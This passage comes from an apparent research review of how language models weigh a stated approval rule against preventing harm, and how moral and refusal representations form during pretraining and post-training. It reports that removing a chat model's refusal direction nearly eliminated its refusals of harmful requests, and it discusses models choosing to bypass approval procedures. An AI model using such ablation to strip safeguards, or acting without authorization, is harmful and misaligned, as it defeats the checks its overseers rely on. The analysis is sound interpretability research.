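With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's choices shifted in the same direction as OLMo 3's. The model broke the rule in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it. It switched directly between following and breaking the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following. This comparison is less reliable because the answers without reasoning failed a validity check set in advance and passed only under a looser standard chosen afterwards.

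The study concludes that when models deliberate, they follow the stated rule whether or not it protects anyone. This fits OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS-20B, but it fits Llama 3.1 less well, because that model became slightly less likely to carry out the harmful rule and moved to a compromise that prevented nothing. Llama 3.1 also shifted away from breaking the rule only about a seventh as much as it shifted away from the violating option in the main test, which may mean that the absent person's loss had some influence on its answers.

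Breaking the rule does less harm here, so it is the utilitarian verdict. Reasoning therefore made all three models less utilitarian, whereas it had made models save more people in driverless-car dilemmas. But all 264 scenarios involve an approval procedure, and developers have good reason to train models not to bypass such procedures. A model could be wary of acting without authorization and still be willing to break a promise or tell a lie to prevent harm. The judgment about which option did less harm also came mainly from two language models. The only human to check any of the scenarios was the author, who reviewed ten and chose to break the rule in nine.

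### Moral representations in base models

If post-training can determine whether a model acts on its judgment, the next question is how much of that judgment exists before post-training. In an earlier paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for an answer in models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. Subtracting the average activations for neutral sentences from the average for morally loaded ones gives a direction in the space of activations. Three collections of text gave three directions, which together define a "moral subspace". The same method applied to requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers gives a refusal direction.

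Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from 1 if they are identical to near 0 if they are unrelated. During OLMo 3's pretraining, the similarity between the moral subspace and its final pretrained form rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, and later stages hardly moved it. By contrast, the base model's nearest equivalent to the finished chat model's refusal direction had a similarity to it of only 0.155, about twice what matched random directions would give.

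The paper compares 0.999 for the moral subspace with 0.155 for refusal, which exaggerates the contrast because the first number compares stages of pretraining and the second compares the base model with the chat model. The base-to-chat figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, still far above 0.155, but part of the remaining difference may come from where the study read the activations. It read refusal at a token that marks the start of the reply in the chat format, and a base model has not learned to use the token that way.

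To find out what influences refusal, the study took 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other. In OLMo 3, copying 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's internal signal for moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on its refusal signal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrower signal of harmfulness, but with so few pairs, the paper's interval for the difference between the two percentages includes zero. Llama 3.1 was an exception, with 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal in a similar test, so the narrow refusal mechanism does not apply to all chat models.

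If choices depended on the same harm signal, the gap between judging and choosing should be smallest where the violating option hurts someone. OLMo 3 did not show this pattern, but the test could only have detected differences of about 40 points or more between kinds of pressure.

Independent work supports the general division between moral representations from pretraining and refusal behaviour added in post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for five kinds of moral concern in pretrained models, and concluded that post-training modifies this structure but does not create it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly the same direction for true and false statements through post-training, while its refusal direction changed. Removing the chat model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful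 requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model cut them only to 95%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in the OLMo base model and a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) suggests instead that safety training reuses a direction the base model already has. It took the refusal direction from chat models, including Llama 3 8B, and found that the corresponding base models' activations varied along it in much the same way. Both findings could be true. A base model may already represent harmfulness along the chat model's refusal direction, even if its activations for harmful and harmless requests differ more along another direction. Post-training would then teach the model to refuse requests it represents as harmful.

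None of this shows that a base model already favours one side of a dilemma. The closest evidence comes from a companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which uses 300 short dilemmas written with Claude's help. Each sets two moral concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Linear probes trained on a base model's activations distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94% accuracy. The probes' directions overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for the two concerns involved as with those for mismatched pairs.

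The paper infers that the model represents the tension between the two concerns and not a judgment that has already settled it. It is plausible that the model represents the tension, but the experiment couldn't have found such a judgment, because the probes only learned to separate dilemmas from neutral text, regardless of whether the nurse was right. A better test would be to train a probe on clear cases of right and wrong action, apply it to both options in a dilemma, and check whether it consistently scores the option that the base model later chooses as more right.
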